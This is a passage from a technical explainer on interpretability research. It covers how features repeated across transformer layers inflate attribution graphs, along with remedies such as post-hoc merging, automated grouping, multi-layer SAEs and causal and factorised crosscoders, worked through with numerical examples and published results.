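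Every active feature is a node before pruning, so L0 is closely related to the number of nodes. The result therefore suggests that a cross-layer graph can reach the same score with fewer nodes, but it doesn't give a ratio for the pruned graphs that people read. Such a ratio would be unstable because two graphs with the same number of nodes can come from very different dictionaries. In the same experiments, the best results for a given final graph size came from training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as wanted and pruning the rest.

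The size of a graph depends at least as much on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used per-layer transcoders on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, with 48 features active per layer on each token. An image takes up 256 tokens, so one image activates about 418,000 features. The researchers capped each graph at 7,500 features, and pruning at the usual thresholds of 80% and 98% generally left fewer than 2,000. They frequently saw near-duplicate visual features and suspect that cross-layer transcoders would help, but they didn't train any for comparison. Comparing the size of these graphs with Anthropic's 55-node acronym graph would be almost useless for measuring the effect of duplicates, because the model, prompt and dictionary all differ.

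A fair ratio would require both kinds of graph for the same prompts, with the same pruning and similar scores. Ameisen and colleagues put paired graphs online for a range of prompts, from which nodes could be counted, but they report path lengths and scores rather than counts. Even with identical thresholds, the count could mislead, because the threshold applies to summed influence, which a strict chain of copies inflates.

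### Complexity with other causes

Ameisen and colleagues write that their cross-layer graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning, although the transcoder has already absorbed many amplification chains. Some of this size comes from the model doing several things at once. Even after the procedure in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by concept, the resulting circuits typically have 30 to 50 named supernodes.

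Another cause is feature splitting, in which a dictionary represents one concept with several narrower features. In the graph for DAG, three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts, though only its first letter mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features seemed to become more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the error nodes while adding nodes for the same concept, and sharing features across layers doesn't prevent this.

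No one appears to have measured what share of a graph's complexity comes from copies. The closest available figure is from the capital-city analogy, where changing to a cross-layer transcoder cut the path length from 3.7 steps to 2.3, a 38% reduction. That figure covers one prompt and one aspect of complexity, and some of the steps removed may have been real steps rather than copies.

It may not be possible to give a single percentage for how much of a graph's inflation comes from repetition across layers, because copying and splitting multiply. If a concept splits into three features in each of six layers, the graph has 18 nodes for it. Merging the copies across layers would leave 3 nodes, a saving of 15. Merging the split features within each layer would leave 6, a saving of 12. These savings add up to 27, but merging all 18 nodes into one would save only 17.

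## Can repeated features be merged after the graph is built?

One remedy is to simplify the finished graph without changing the per-layer dictionaries. This involves identifying nodes that are copies of one another, linking them into lineages, and replacing each lineage with a single node whose edges are the sums of the copies' edges. Researchers at Anthropic do a broader version of this by hand, grouping nodes into supernodes, and several teams have since tried to automate the grouping.

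### Finding the copies

Decoder vectors, activations and graph neighbours can all help identify copies, but they sometimes give different results. Comparing decoder vectors requires only the weights, while correlating activations, as Balcells and colleagues did, requires a large sample of text. A feature's graph neighbours, the nodes it receives input from and sends output to, are specific to one prompt. On a legal text, the GPT2-small features for "evidence" and for court evidence might have nearly the same neighbours, but their activations across many texts would differ.

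Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced an early method that uses only weights, called SAE Match. It treats the dictionaries of two layers as the same list in a different order, and looks for the one-to-one pairing P that minimises the total squared distance between paired decoder vectors:

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′_P(i)‖²

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i in one layer and d′_P(i) is that of its partner in the other. Every pairing uses each vector exactly once, so their lengths add the same amount to every total. The best pairing is therefore the one with the largest sum of dot products, which standard algorithms for assignment problems can find. Balagansky and colleagues mostly matched features using encoder and decoder weights together. Using decoder weights alone worked about as well, but using encoder weights alone worked poorly.

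The method also corrects for scale. These SAEs set a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, and the thresholds grow with depth as the residual vector gets longer. SAE Match multiplies each feature's decoder vector by its threshold and divides its encoder vector by the same threshold, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The rescaled decoder vector is the smallest contribution the feature makes when active.

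This rescaling can change which features are paired. Suppose each of two layers has one feature with threshold 1 and one with threshold 3. Pairing features with equal thresholds gives two cosine similarities of 0.8, and pairing features with unequal thresholds gives two of 0.9. Without rescaling, the unequal pairing has the higher total, 1.8 compared with 1.6. Rescaling multiplies each similarity by the product of the two thresholds, so the equal pairing then has the higher total, 0.8 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.0 compared with 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9 = 5.4.

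Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma 2, a Google model with 26 layers. They had a language model compare the written descriptions of paired features and label each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. It labelled almost no pairs in the first layers as the same, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Features that started in layers 10, 12 and 20 gradually became less similar to their matches in later layers, but the similarity remained significant for about five layers.

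Balcells and colleagues found the opposite trend in GPT2-small, where late layers had the fewest matches. The dictionaries may account for part of the difference. Gemma's SAEs had between 59 and 141 active features per token in the first five layers, and between 68 and 83 in the next twenty. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs whose counts varied less across layers, the matched features predicted the next layer's residual stream better. The length of a lineage therefore depends partly on how the dictionaries were trained.

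In another test, they skipped a layer and used the matched features to predict the residual stream one layer later. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. However, passing the earlier layer's SAE reconstruction forward without any matching worked at least as well. The test is therefore better evidence that neighbouring streams are similar than that the matches are good.

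A one-to-one rule also gives every feature a partner, even if no real copy exists. If one country feature splits into two in the next layer, the rule can match it with only one of them and must match the other with a leftover feature. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to one. But they found that pairs at a small distance tended to have similar meanings, so a merging program could set a maximum distance and leave features without a close enough partner unmatched.

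*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) extends the comparison to features from SAEs on attention and MLP outputs, as well as the residual stream. It links features by the cosine similarity of their directions, again without running any text through the model, and the links form a flow graph that shows where features originate, continue and vanish. The additional dictionaries help with merging. If a residual stream feature resembles only a feature in the previous layer's residual stream, the model probably carried it forward. If it also resembles an MLP feature, the MLP may have written it again.

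The same paper reports that using flow graphs to change several linked features at once can improve steering. This is some evidence that linked features work together, but steering could improve even if some links were wrong. Droste and colleagues also found that cosine similarity misses many causal links. Many of the missed links are probably transformations, which should not be merged, but cosine similarity would also miss a feature that an MLP relays in a new direction.

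Both methods match SAE features, while attribution graphs mostly use transcoders. Two transcoder features with parallel decoder vectors write in the same direction in the residual stream, but they may respond to different inputs. Merging them safely would require comparing their inputs as well as their outputs.

### Summing the edges

Let C be a lineage with copies c₁ to c_k. The merged edge from an outside node s to C is the sum of the edges from s to each copy, and the merged edge from C to a target t is the sum of the edges from each copy to t. If no copy feeds into another, the merge loses nothing of importance when all the copies have the same inputs and outputs up to scale:

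edge(s → cᵢ) = pᵢ × x_s

edge(cᵢ → t) = qᵢ × y_t

The numbers x_s and y_t are the same for every copy, while pᵢ and qᵢ are the scales for copy i. For example, one copy might receive 2 from "Copenhagen" and 1 from "capital", and another might receive 4 and 2. Both take two thirds of their input from "Copenhagen", and so does the merged node, which receives 6 and 3. Merging does not change the influence of each input on each target through the lineage. The only information lost is how that influence was divided between the copies, and a program can keep it by storing pᵢ and qᵢ for each copy.

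If the copies have different inputs and outputs, merging them can create paths that weren't in the original graph. Suppose one copy receives an input of 4 from "Copenhagen" and affects only a Denmark feature, while another receives an input of 4 from "capital" and affects only a feature that promotes country names. The merged node receives half of its input from each word and affects both targets. The merged graph would therefore attribute half of the node's effect on the Denmark feature to "capital", which didn't contribute to it.

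Merging can also hide conflicts between edges of opposite sign. If one copy has an edge of +3 to some target and another has an edge of −2, the merged edge is +1. This changes the influence measure, which uses absolute values. Suppose the target's only other input is +4. Before merging, the two copies supply 5 of the 9 units of absolute input, or 56%. Afterwards, the lineage supplies 1 of 5, or 20%. Keeping separate totals for positive and negative edges avoids this, but requires two edges instead of one.

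When copies activate each other, merging them produces edges from the merged node to itself. In the amplified case from earlier, the copies write 1.0, 0.5 and 0.75. If these are taken as their activations, the total is 2.25, of which 1.0 comes from outside the lineage and 1.25 from edges between copies. If the program drops those internal edges, the incoming edges no longer add up to the lineage's activity. The program could instead record that the node receives 1.0 and amplifies it by a factor of 2.25.

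To calculate the edge between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues add up each target node's inputs from the source group, then take a weighted average over the nodes in the target group. Each node's weight, which they call frac_external, is larger when more of its input comes from outside its group. In an amplification chain, the first copy would therefore largely determine where the merged node's input appears to come from.

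Merging can raise a graph's scores even though the transcoders haven't improved. In the earlier chain of six copies and a logit, every node gets 10% of its input from an error node, and the replacement score is 0.48. Suppose all six copies have an activation of 1, and merging sums their edges to other nodes and drops the edges between them. The lineage then receives 0.9 from the prompt and 0.6 from error nodes, and the replacement score rises to (0.9/1.5) × 0.9 = 0.54. This score is therefore not a fair way to compare a merged graph with an unmerged one.

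### Interleaved lineages

An attribution graph has no cycles, since every edge between features leads to a later layer. Merging repeated features can create cycles. If the mutually reinforcing Copenhagen and Denmark features in the capital-city graph are merged into one Copenhagen node and one Denmark node, each node has an edge to the other, and the reader can't tell which came first.

The loss of order also distorts influence. Consider a single path from the prompt through a Copenhagen feature in layer 1, a Denmark feature in layer 2 and a Copenhagen feature in layer 3 to the answer, with edges of 5, 4 and 2 into the three features. All the influence on the answer passes through Denmark, so Denmark's influence is 1. After merging, Copenhagen receives 5 from the prompt and 2 from Denmark, and the graph contains a direct route from the prompt through Copenhagen to the answer that bypasses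 Denmark. The influence formula now also counts trips round the loop, including ones with more steps than the model has layers. Denmark's influence comes to

2/7 + (2/7)² + (2/7)³ + … = 0.4

A compromise is to merge copies only when no node from another lineage acts between them. For example, Copenhagen features in layers 1 to 3, a Denmark feature in layer 4 and Copenhagen features in layers 5 and 6 would become three nodes, in the order Copenhagen, Denmark, Copenhagen. This saves less space than merging each lineage completely, but it preserves the alternation.

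Even this rule can produce a cycle. Suppose Copenhagen and Denmark both have copies in layers 1 and 2, and each layer-1 feature activates the other lineage's layer-2 feature. Nothing comes between the two copies in either lineage, yet merging both pairs again creates edges in both directions. A program can prevent this by merging one pair at a time and rejecting any merge that would create a cycle in the current graph. The order in which the program tries the merges may then affect which copies are merged.

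### Grouping by hand

Supernodes are looser groupings than lineages. Ameisen and colleagues group nodes that share a property relevant to the prompt and the claim they want to illustrate, which may be the contexts in which the features are active, the tokens they promote or their edges in the graph. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode combines a feature for the full name with features for "Michael", features for other celebrities and a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. These features contribute to the same part of the explanation, although they are not copies of one feature.

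Ameisen and colleagues generally want the nodes in a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes with the same sign, which should exclude the +3 and −2 case. They tried to automate the grouping, including by clustering on decoder vectors and on the graph's adjacency matrix, but no method could produce the full range of groupings their explanations required. One reason may be that the right grouping depends on the question. The differences between the three "Digital" features didn't matter for the DAG acronym, but they might for another prompt.

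They describe the manual work as labour-intensive and somewhat subjective, and think it probably loses information. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge. A supernode made for one prompt is also hard to reuse, because another prompt may activate a different subset of related features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours.

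### Automated grouping

Patel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features. For each feature in a pruned graph, the model wrote a short description based on five texts that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then formed groups from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, and revised the groups. It was instructed to keep features that represent a concept separate from those that promote or suppress the word for it. The process cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of roughly 585.

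The researchers compared these groups with human annotations of 15 graphs, all for Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders. In a feature test, a language model received a group's description and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. In a text test, it had to pick which five of ten texts activate features in the group. Guessing would score 10% on the feature test and 50% on the text test.

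| Grouping | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Automated, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The text test is close to a tie, and the human groups were slightly ahead when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. The automated groups' lead in the feature test is less impressive than it looks, because the program groups features by their descriptions and the test measures whether those descriptions fit together. Humans may also group features by their edges, which the descriptions leave out. The wrong answers in the test come from ungrouped features, so these answers may also become easier to rule out as the program groups more of the relevant features.

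Patel and colleagues tested 100 questions such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the program missed the relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. The groups therefore affect the answer, but a group labelled "Texas" could pass both tests even if it left out several copies or included a few unrelated features.

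The program ignores layers, token positions and the edges between features, so it can merge interleaved lineages or copies with different inputs. On arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier research had established.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups components by what they do in the graph. The components are individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than dictionary features. For each neuron and prompt, the method computes how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron contributes to each of the model's top five output logits. The similarity of two neurons is the harmonic mean of their input and output similarities, with negative values set to zero, averaged over the prompts where both neurons appear. Neurons must be similar in both inputs and outputs to end up in the same cluster,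 because the harmonic mean is low when either similarity is low. For example, an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5.

This deals with much of the sign problem. Arora and colleagues measured the share of pairs within each cluster whose contributions to the output logits all had opposite signs. It was 0.1% with 16 clusters and 0.0% with 64. Three standard clustering methods applied directly to the same data gave shares between 10.3% and 22.5%. However, this measure omits pairs that conflict on some outputs and agree on others. It would also miss two neurons that push an intermediate feature in opposite directions but both favour the final answer through other routes.

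The clusters were not sharply separated either. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct clusters, they scored 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. The researchers choose the number of clusters by hand, so some of the subjectivity remains.

Arora and colleagues found more direct evidence that the clusters are meaningful by setting them to zero. Llama originally completed the Dallas question with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. Removing a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing an inhibitory cluster associated with southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%. If a merge had combined these two clusters, their opposite effects would have partly cancelled. Removing most of the other clusters individually had little effect.

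There is less evidence for other automated methods. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares its groups with matched random ones but not with those from any other clustering method. It covers only two-step factual questions on one model and does not report how much the results depend on the thresholds in its grouping rules.

### Keeping the original graph

Merging features after the graph is built preserves the original graph. If a merged node has a puzzling edge, a researcher can check whether that edge differs between two of the copies and split them again. Researchers can also group the same graph's features in different ways for different questions.

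*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) builds this idea into a hierarchy. The original graph is the finest level, and each coarser level merges nodes with strong connections to one another, so a reader could zoom in and out. But nodes with strong connections don't necessarily do the same thing. The Copenhagen and Denmark features, for example, reinforce each other and could easily be merged. Uddin and colleagues report that their circuits preserve 91% of behaviour on modular arithmetic, but their pipeline has several other stages, so this figure is weak evidence that the merges are sound.

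Merging can't recover anything missing from the original graph, such as a copy of a feature that a transcoder failed to learn. It also doesn't save computation, because the program has to calculate every copy's edges before adding them up.

Merging before pruning would at least prevent copies from crowding out other features. But it would require matching thousands of unpruned nodes, and doing this with written descriptions would be slow and expensive. Matching by weights would work better, because a program can compute the matches once for a set of dictionaries and reuse them for every prompt.

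## Can one dictionary be shared by all layers?

If every layer used the same dictionary from the start, nobody would have to match copies of a feature afterwards. The two main designs for such a dictionary define a feature differently. In a multi-layer SAE, a feature is a fixed direction that may be active at some layers and inactive at others. In a crosscoder, a feature has a single activation per token for all layers, but its direction can change from layer to layer.

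### One direction for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, applied one encoder and one decoder to the residual stream after every layer:

h_ℓ = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x_ℓ − b))

x̂_ℓ = W_dec h_ℓ + b

Here x_ℓ is a token's residual vector after layer ℓ, and TopK sets all but the k largest entries to zero (k was usually 32). Because the weights are the same at every layer, a token in a 24-layer model provides 24 separate training examples, and training takes about as much compute as training 24 single-layer SAEs on the same number of tokens. On three small Pythia models, the shared dictionary reconstructed each layer about as well as a dictionary of the same size trained on that layer alone.

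Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, as a carried feature should. To check this, they treated a feature's activations across layers as a probability distribution over layer numbers and computed its variance. The variance is zero for a feature active only at layer 5, and 2/3 for one equally active at layers 4, 5 and 6. If a feature is active only at layer 4 on half of its tokens and only at layer 6 on the other half, its variance is zero for any single token but 1 over the whole dataset.

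Real features mostly resembled this last case. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance of a single feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, depending on the model. But the variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's variance over the dataset. So the same feature is active at many different layers across a large text sample, but tends to be active at just one layer on any one token.

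This seems to contradict the idea that features persist, but the design may make them active across fewer consecutive layers. If a feature's direction drifts, as Lindsey and colleagues observed, a fixed direction will stop matching it after a few layers and another feature will activate instead. Lawson and colleagues also rescale every residual vector to the same variance before encoding it. Because the rest of the vector grows with depth, this rescaling makes a carried signal weaker at each layer, and it may drop out of the top 32.

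To test the effect of directions changing between layers, they used a tuned lens, a linear map for each layer that translates its residual vectors into the coordinates of the last layer. Features were then active at somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The lens is only a partial correction, because it is trained to predict the model's output rather than to align individual features.

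A multi-layer SAE solves the matching problem for features that keep their direction, since the copies have the same index. It doesn't make the graph smaller, because each feature still has a separate activation at each layer and needs a separate node wherever it is active.

Lawson and colleagues began with a design that joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector and encodes them together, which is essentially a crosscoder. They abandoned it because a single set of activations can't show where in the model a feature is active. They also doubted that encoding all layers jointly made sense, because early layers mainly represent the token itself, while later ones may represent complex properties of the context.

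### One activation for all layers

A crosscoder adds up evidence from several layers to compute a feature's activation, and then uses that activation to reconstruct all of them. If a^ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, the equations that Lindsey and colleagues give are

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ a^ℓ + b_enc)

â^ℓ = W_dec^ℓ f + b_dec^ℓ

The list f has no layer index, but each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices. The same feature can therefore point in one direction at layer 3 and a different one at layer 12. It counts as the same feature because it is active on the same tokens at both layers.

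Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

Σ_ℓ ‖a^ℓ − â^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (Σ_ℓ ‖d_i^ℓ‖)

Here d_i^ℓ is the decoder vector of feature i at layer ℓ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the sum of the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors. The obvious alternative is to treat these vectors as one long vector and take its length, √(Σ_ℓ ‖d_i^ℓ‖²).

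The choice between summing the decoder norms and taking their joint norm affects how strongly training favours shared features. Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length 3 in one layer and 4 in another. Per unit of activation, its penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 under the sum and 5 under the joint norm. Two separate features, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 7 under either rule, so only the joint norm lowers the penalty for sharing. If a feature has decoder vectors of equal length in 18 layers, its penalty under the joint norm is about 4.2 times the length of one vector, compared with 18 times under the sum.

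Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, which let them compare a crosscoder's loss directly with that of ordinary SAEs. They note that the joint norm achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features across the whole model, and may be preferable when the goal doesn't include finding layer-specific features.

Researchers also train crosscoders on two different models, rather than on several layers of one model, to find which features the models share. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* found that in this setting the sum produces some features that exist in only one of the models, whereas the joint norm doesn't. The exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

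Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data when the dictionary had too few features. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive feature therefore has to account for more of the data to be included. If the same thing happens across layers, a small crosscoder will do worst on features that exist in only a few layers, which may well be the ones that mark a new step in the computation.

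### Reading from the future

The crosscoder described so far is acausal, meaning that its features read from all the layers they reconstruct, including the late ones. This is a problem for circuit analysis. Suppose a feature's activation is half the amount of some direction at layer 2 plus half the amount at layer 8. If the amount is 2 at both layers, the activation is 2, and the crosscoder reconstructs both layers correctly. If an experimenter then erases the direction after layer 5, the amount at layer 8 falls to 0 and the activation to 1, so the crosscoder reconstructs layer 2 as 1. But the real amount at layer 2 is still 2, since nothing after layer 5 can change it.

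A feature whose encoder reads from several layers has no proper place in a causal graph. Suppose it reads from layers 2 through 8. If its node were placed at layer 2, it would need incoming edges from later layers. Placing the node at layer 8 would put its inputs in the right order, but it couldn't have edges to features in layers 3 to 7, even if the signal from layer 2 activated them. A researcher would first have to establish where the model forms the feature, for example by intervening on the model, or train a new encoder that reads from only one layer.

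Causal crosscoders impose this restriction from the beginning:

| Type | A feature reads from | It reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | one layer | only later activity, such as MLP outputs |

The cross-layer transcoder is a strictly causal crosscoder, closely related to the weakly causal kind. The meaning of "causal" varies somewhat between papers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses it for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires only that a feature read from no layer later than the one in question, which also covers the weakly causal type.

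Weakly causal features shorten circuits. Suppose feature j reads from layer 1 and writes to every later layer, and feature i reads from layer 10. If j's contribution to layer 10 activates i, the graph needs only one edge from j to i, whereas separate SAEs would need a chain of copies between them. The hypothetical circuit that takes 13 features with separate SAEs would take three with an ideal crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal account probably differs from what the underlying model does.

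A strictly causal crosscoder can't represent what attention computes, because it reads from only one token. One proposed solution is to freeze the attention pattern, as circuit tracing now does.

### The first crosscoders

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues compared 18 separate SAEs, one for each layer of a model, with a single acausal crosscoder for all the layers. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss on new text, including the sparsity penalty. This is good evidence that the layers contain a lot of redundant structure, because one crosscoder feature could represent what would otherwise require several SAE features.

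The comparison is less favourable to the crosscoder at equal compute. Every crosscoder feature has an encoder and a decoder vector for each of the 18 layers, so a crosscoder with a million features takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with a million features each. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute of the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The crosscoder was far better at describing the whole model with few active features, partly because of how those features are counted. A feature present in all 18 layers counts 18 times for the separate SAEs and once for the crosscoder, even though the crosscoder stores 18 decoder vectors for it. This count matches the number of nodes a reader would see, but one label for all 18 layers is simpler only if the feature means the same thing in each layer.

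To see how far features extend, the researchers plotted the lengths of the decoder vectors for 50 randomly chosen features. Most were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. In some, the strength dropped suddenly, which suggests a local feature, but more often it faded gradually. Many features had substantial strength across most or all layers.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried to save compute by restricting every feature to a window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss changed at a fairly steady rate, so no window size stood out as the best compromise. Limiting each feature to one input layer, as in a weakly causal crosscoder, made training slightly more efficient than in the acausal version, but three to four times as many features were needed to perform equally well. That is a large increase in exchange for features that can go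 into a causal graph, although they thought that faster code might let the design train with less compute than separate SAEs.

### How many layers drive a feature?

The length of a decoder vector shows where a feature writes, but not which layers determine whether it is active. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured both in *fmxcoders* and got very different results. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of each of four models, GPT2-small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma2-2B.

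Their norm coherence is the sum of a feature's decoder lengths divided by the largest of them. It ranges from 1, when all the weight is in one layer, to 8, when the weight is equal in all eight. For functional coherence, they set the input from one layer to zero and recompute the feature's activation z. The sensitivity to layer ℓ is the average relative change,

S_ℓ = average of |z − z without ℓ| / (z + ε)

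where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Functional coherence is the sum of the eight sensitivities divided by the largest. For example, suppose that a feature has an activation of 10, of which one layer supplies 7, three layers supply 1 each and four supply nothing. The sensitivities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and four zeros, which gives a functional coherence of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If all eight layers supplied 1.25, it would be 8.

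In the crosscoder for Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence only about 2. The typical feature writes to all eight layers but takes most of its input from one or two.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn cross-layer features and attribute it to two properties of the standard crosscoder. Nothing in the architecture connects a feature's vectors in different layers, because each layer has independent matrices and its own loss term. There is also no penalty for relying on a single layer.

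However, a crosscoder can get this low score even when it represents a shared feature correctly. If the residual stream carries a feature unchanged through eight layers, any one of them contains enough information to detect it. A crosscoder could read the feature at one layer and correctly write it to all eight, which would give a norm coherence of 8 and a functional coherence of 1. A weakly causal crosscoder has this structure by design. Low functional coherence therefore shows that the activation depends on few layers, but the feature may be present in many more.

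Tokens on which the feature is inactive could also distort the metric, because the published formula averages over all tokens. If removing a layer activates the feature on such a token, the denominator is only ε, which Demou and colleagues set to 10⁻⁸, so the relative change is enormous. A few such tokens could dominate one layer's sensitivity and push functional coherence towards 1, unless the code excludes them.

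### Factorising and masking

The remedy that Demou and colleagues propose, the factorised masked crosscoder or fmxcoder, changes both the weights and the training. It builds every layer's encoder and decoder vectors from a common stock of parts. In the simpler of two versions, the encoder weight that connects dimension j of the residual vector at layer ℓ to feature i is

E(j, i, ℓ) = Σ_r W(j, r) × U(i, r) × V(ℓ, r)

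Each part r consists of a direction W and a pattern V of strengths across layers, and U(i, r) sets how much of it goes into feature i. A training step that improves a feature at one layer therefore also changes it at others. The main version, called a tensor ring, replaces the three numbers in each product with small matrices, which lets the same layer pattern work differently for different features. Demou and colleagues gave it about as many parameters as the standard crosscoder, so its advantage doesn't come from a larger dictionary.

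During training, masking sets each layer's input to zero with probability p, independently for each token, while the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. With the usual p of 0.05, about a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. If a feature reads from only one layer, it is lost whenever that layer is masked, and reconstruction gets worse in every layer it writes to. A feature that reads from several layers loses only part of its input when one of them is masked.

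To test feature quality, the researchers picked the single feature that best separates the classes in each of six text classification tasks, such as recognising a text's language or topic. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, out of 100.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
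| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder was much worse than separate SAEs on three models and slightly better on GPT2-small. It also had the largest reconstruction error on all four models. Factorised crosscoders, with or without masking, reduced this error by 25% to 50%. On Gemma2-2B, their squared error was still about 2.0, compared with 1.6 for the SAEs and 3.3 for the standard crosscoder.

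Masking and factorisation together roughly doubled functional coherence, from about 2 to 4, but neither was enough on its own. Masking during training is very similar to the operation that defines the metric, so the higher score isn't surprising. More independent evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, which classified features by whether the tokens that activate them share a meaning or only a surface pattern. It found between 128 and 405 meaningful features in each standard crosscoder, and between 1,195 and 3,319 in each factorised and masked one. In the fmxcoder for Gemma2-2B, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9 and one for digits had 1.0, although their norm coherences were similar, at 6.7 and 5.8.

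The classification scores undermine the idea that features are better because more layers drive them. The best scores came from factorisation without masking, where functional coherence was no higher than in a standard crosscoder. Adding masking lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points. The gain on these tasks therefore seems to come from factorisation rather than coherence. The counts of meaningful features can't resolve the question, because they cover only the standard crosscoder and the version with both changes.

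Each result in the table comes from a single training run, with one dictionary size and eight neighbouring layers, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds across a whole model. The crosscoders also control sparsity by keeping a fixed average of 64 active features per token, whereas Lindsey and colleagues used a penalty on decoder lengths. Without that penalty, training does less to shrink decoder vectors in layers where they contribute little, which may partly explain why norm coherence was so high.

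Higher functional coherence may even be a disadvantage for circuit analysis. An fmxcoder is acausal, and masking trains its features to draw on more layers. The more evenly a feature depends on all eight layers, the harder it is to assign it to one layer in a causal graph.

### What a shared label can establish

In the transformed case, layer 3 reads the Copenhagen direction v and writes w for "the answer is a country". The sparsity penalty pushes a crosscoder, like an SAE, to merge the two into one feature. If all lengths and the activation equal 1, using one feature that writes v in all four layers and another that writes w in the last two gives a sum penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. A single feature that writes v in layers 1 and 2 and v + w in layers 3 and 4 gives an equally good reconstruction, with a penalty of only 1 + 1 + √2 + √2, or about 4.8. The joint norm is also lower for the single feature,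 at about 2.4 compared with 3.4.

The crosscoder would thus put the city and the conclusion drawn from it under one label, and the step between them would disappear from the graph. This happens only if v and w always occur together. If the training text contains enough tokens where the model represents Copenhagen without concluding that the answer is a country, a single feature will cause reconstruction errors, which training can reduce by learning separate features for v and w.

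Comparing decoder directions helps find suspicious cases but can't resolve them. In crosscoders for two models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most shared features have nearly parallel decoder vectors, while others have lower cosine similarities, some of them negative. They interpret these less aligned features as "same features, used differently", but caution that it is still hard to show that differences between features reflect differences in how the models process information.

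Lindsey and colleagues came closer to isolating new steps when they compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. Their crosscoder took only the stream as input but reconstructed both. Some of its features write to both, while two clearly separate groups write only to the stream or only to the MLP's output. The output-only features often seemed to represent a more abstract concept than their inputs. For example, one was active on words for uniqueness, and its inputs were features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional".

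Even this design would miss the step from v to w. Both are active on the same tokens, so one feature could write v before the MLP and w after it, and would fall in the group that writes to both. A feature that the MLP merely relays in a new direction would look identical. The two cases differ in what later layers do with w, which a crosscoder's activations don't show. As Shi and colleagues point out, a feature can fit its description well without the network using it, so a claim about what a feature does requires intervening and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

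## How does a cross-layer transcoder replace many copies with one feature?

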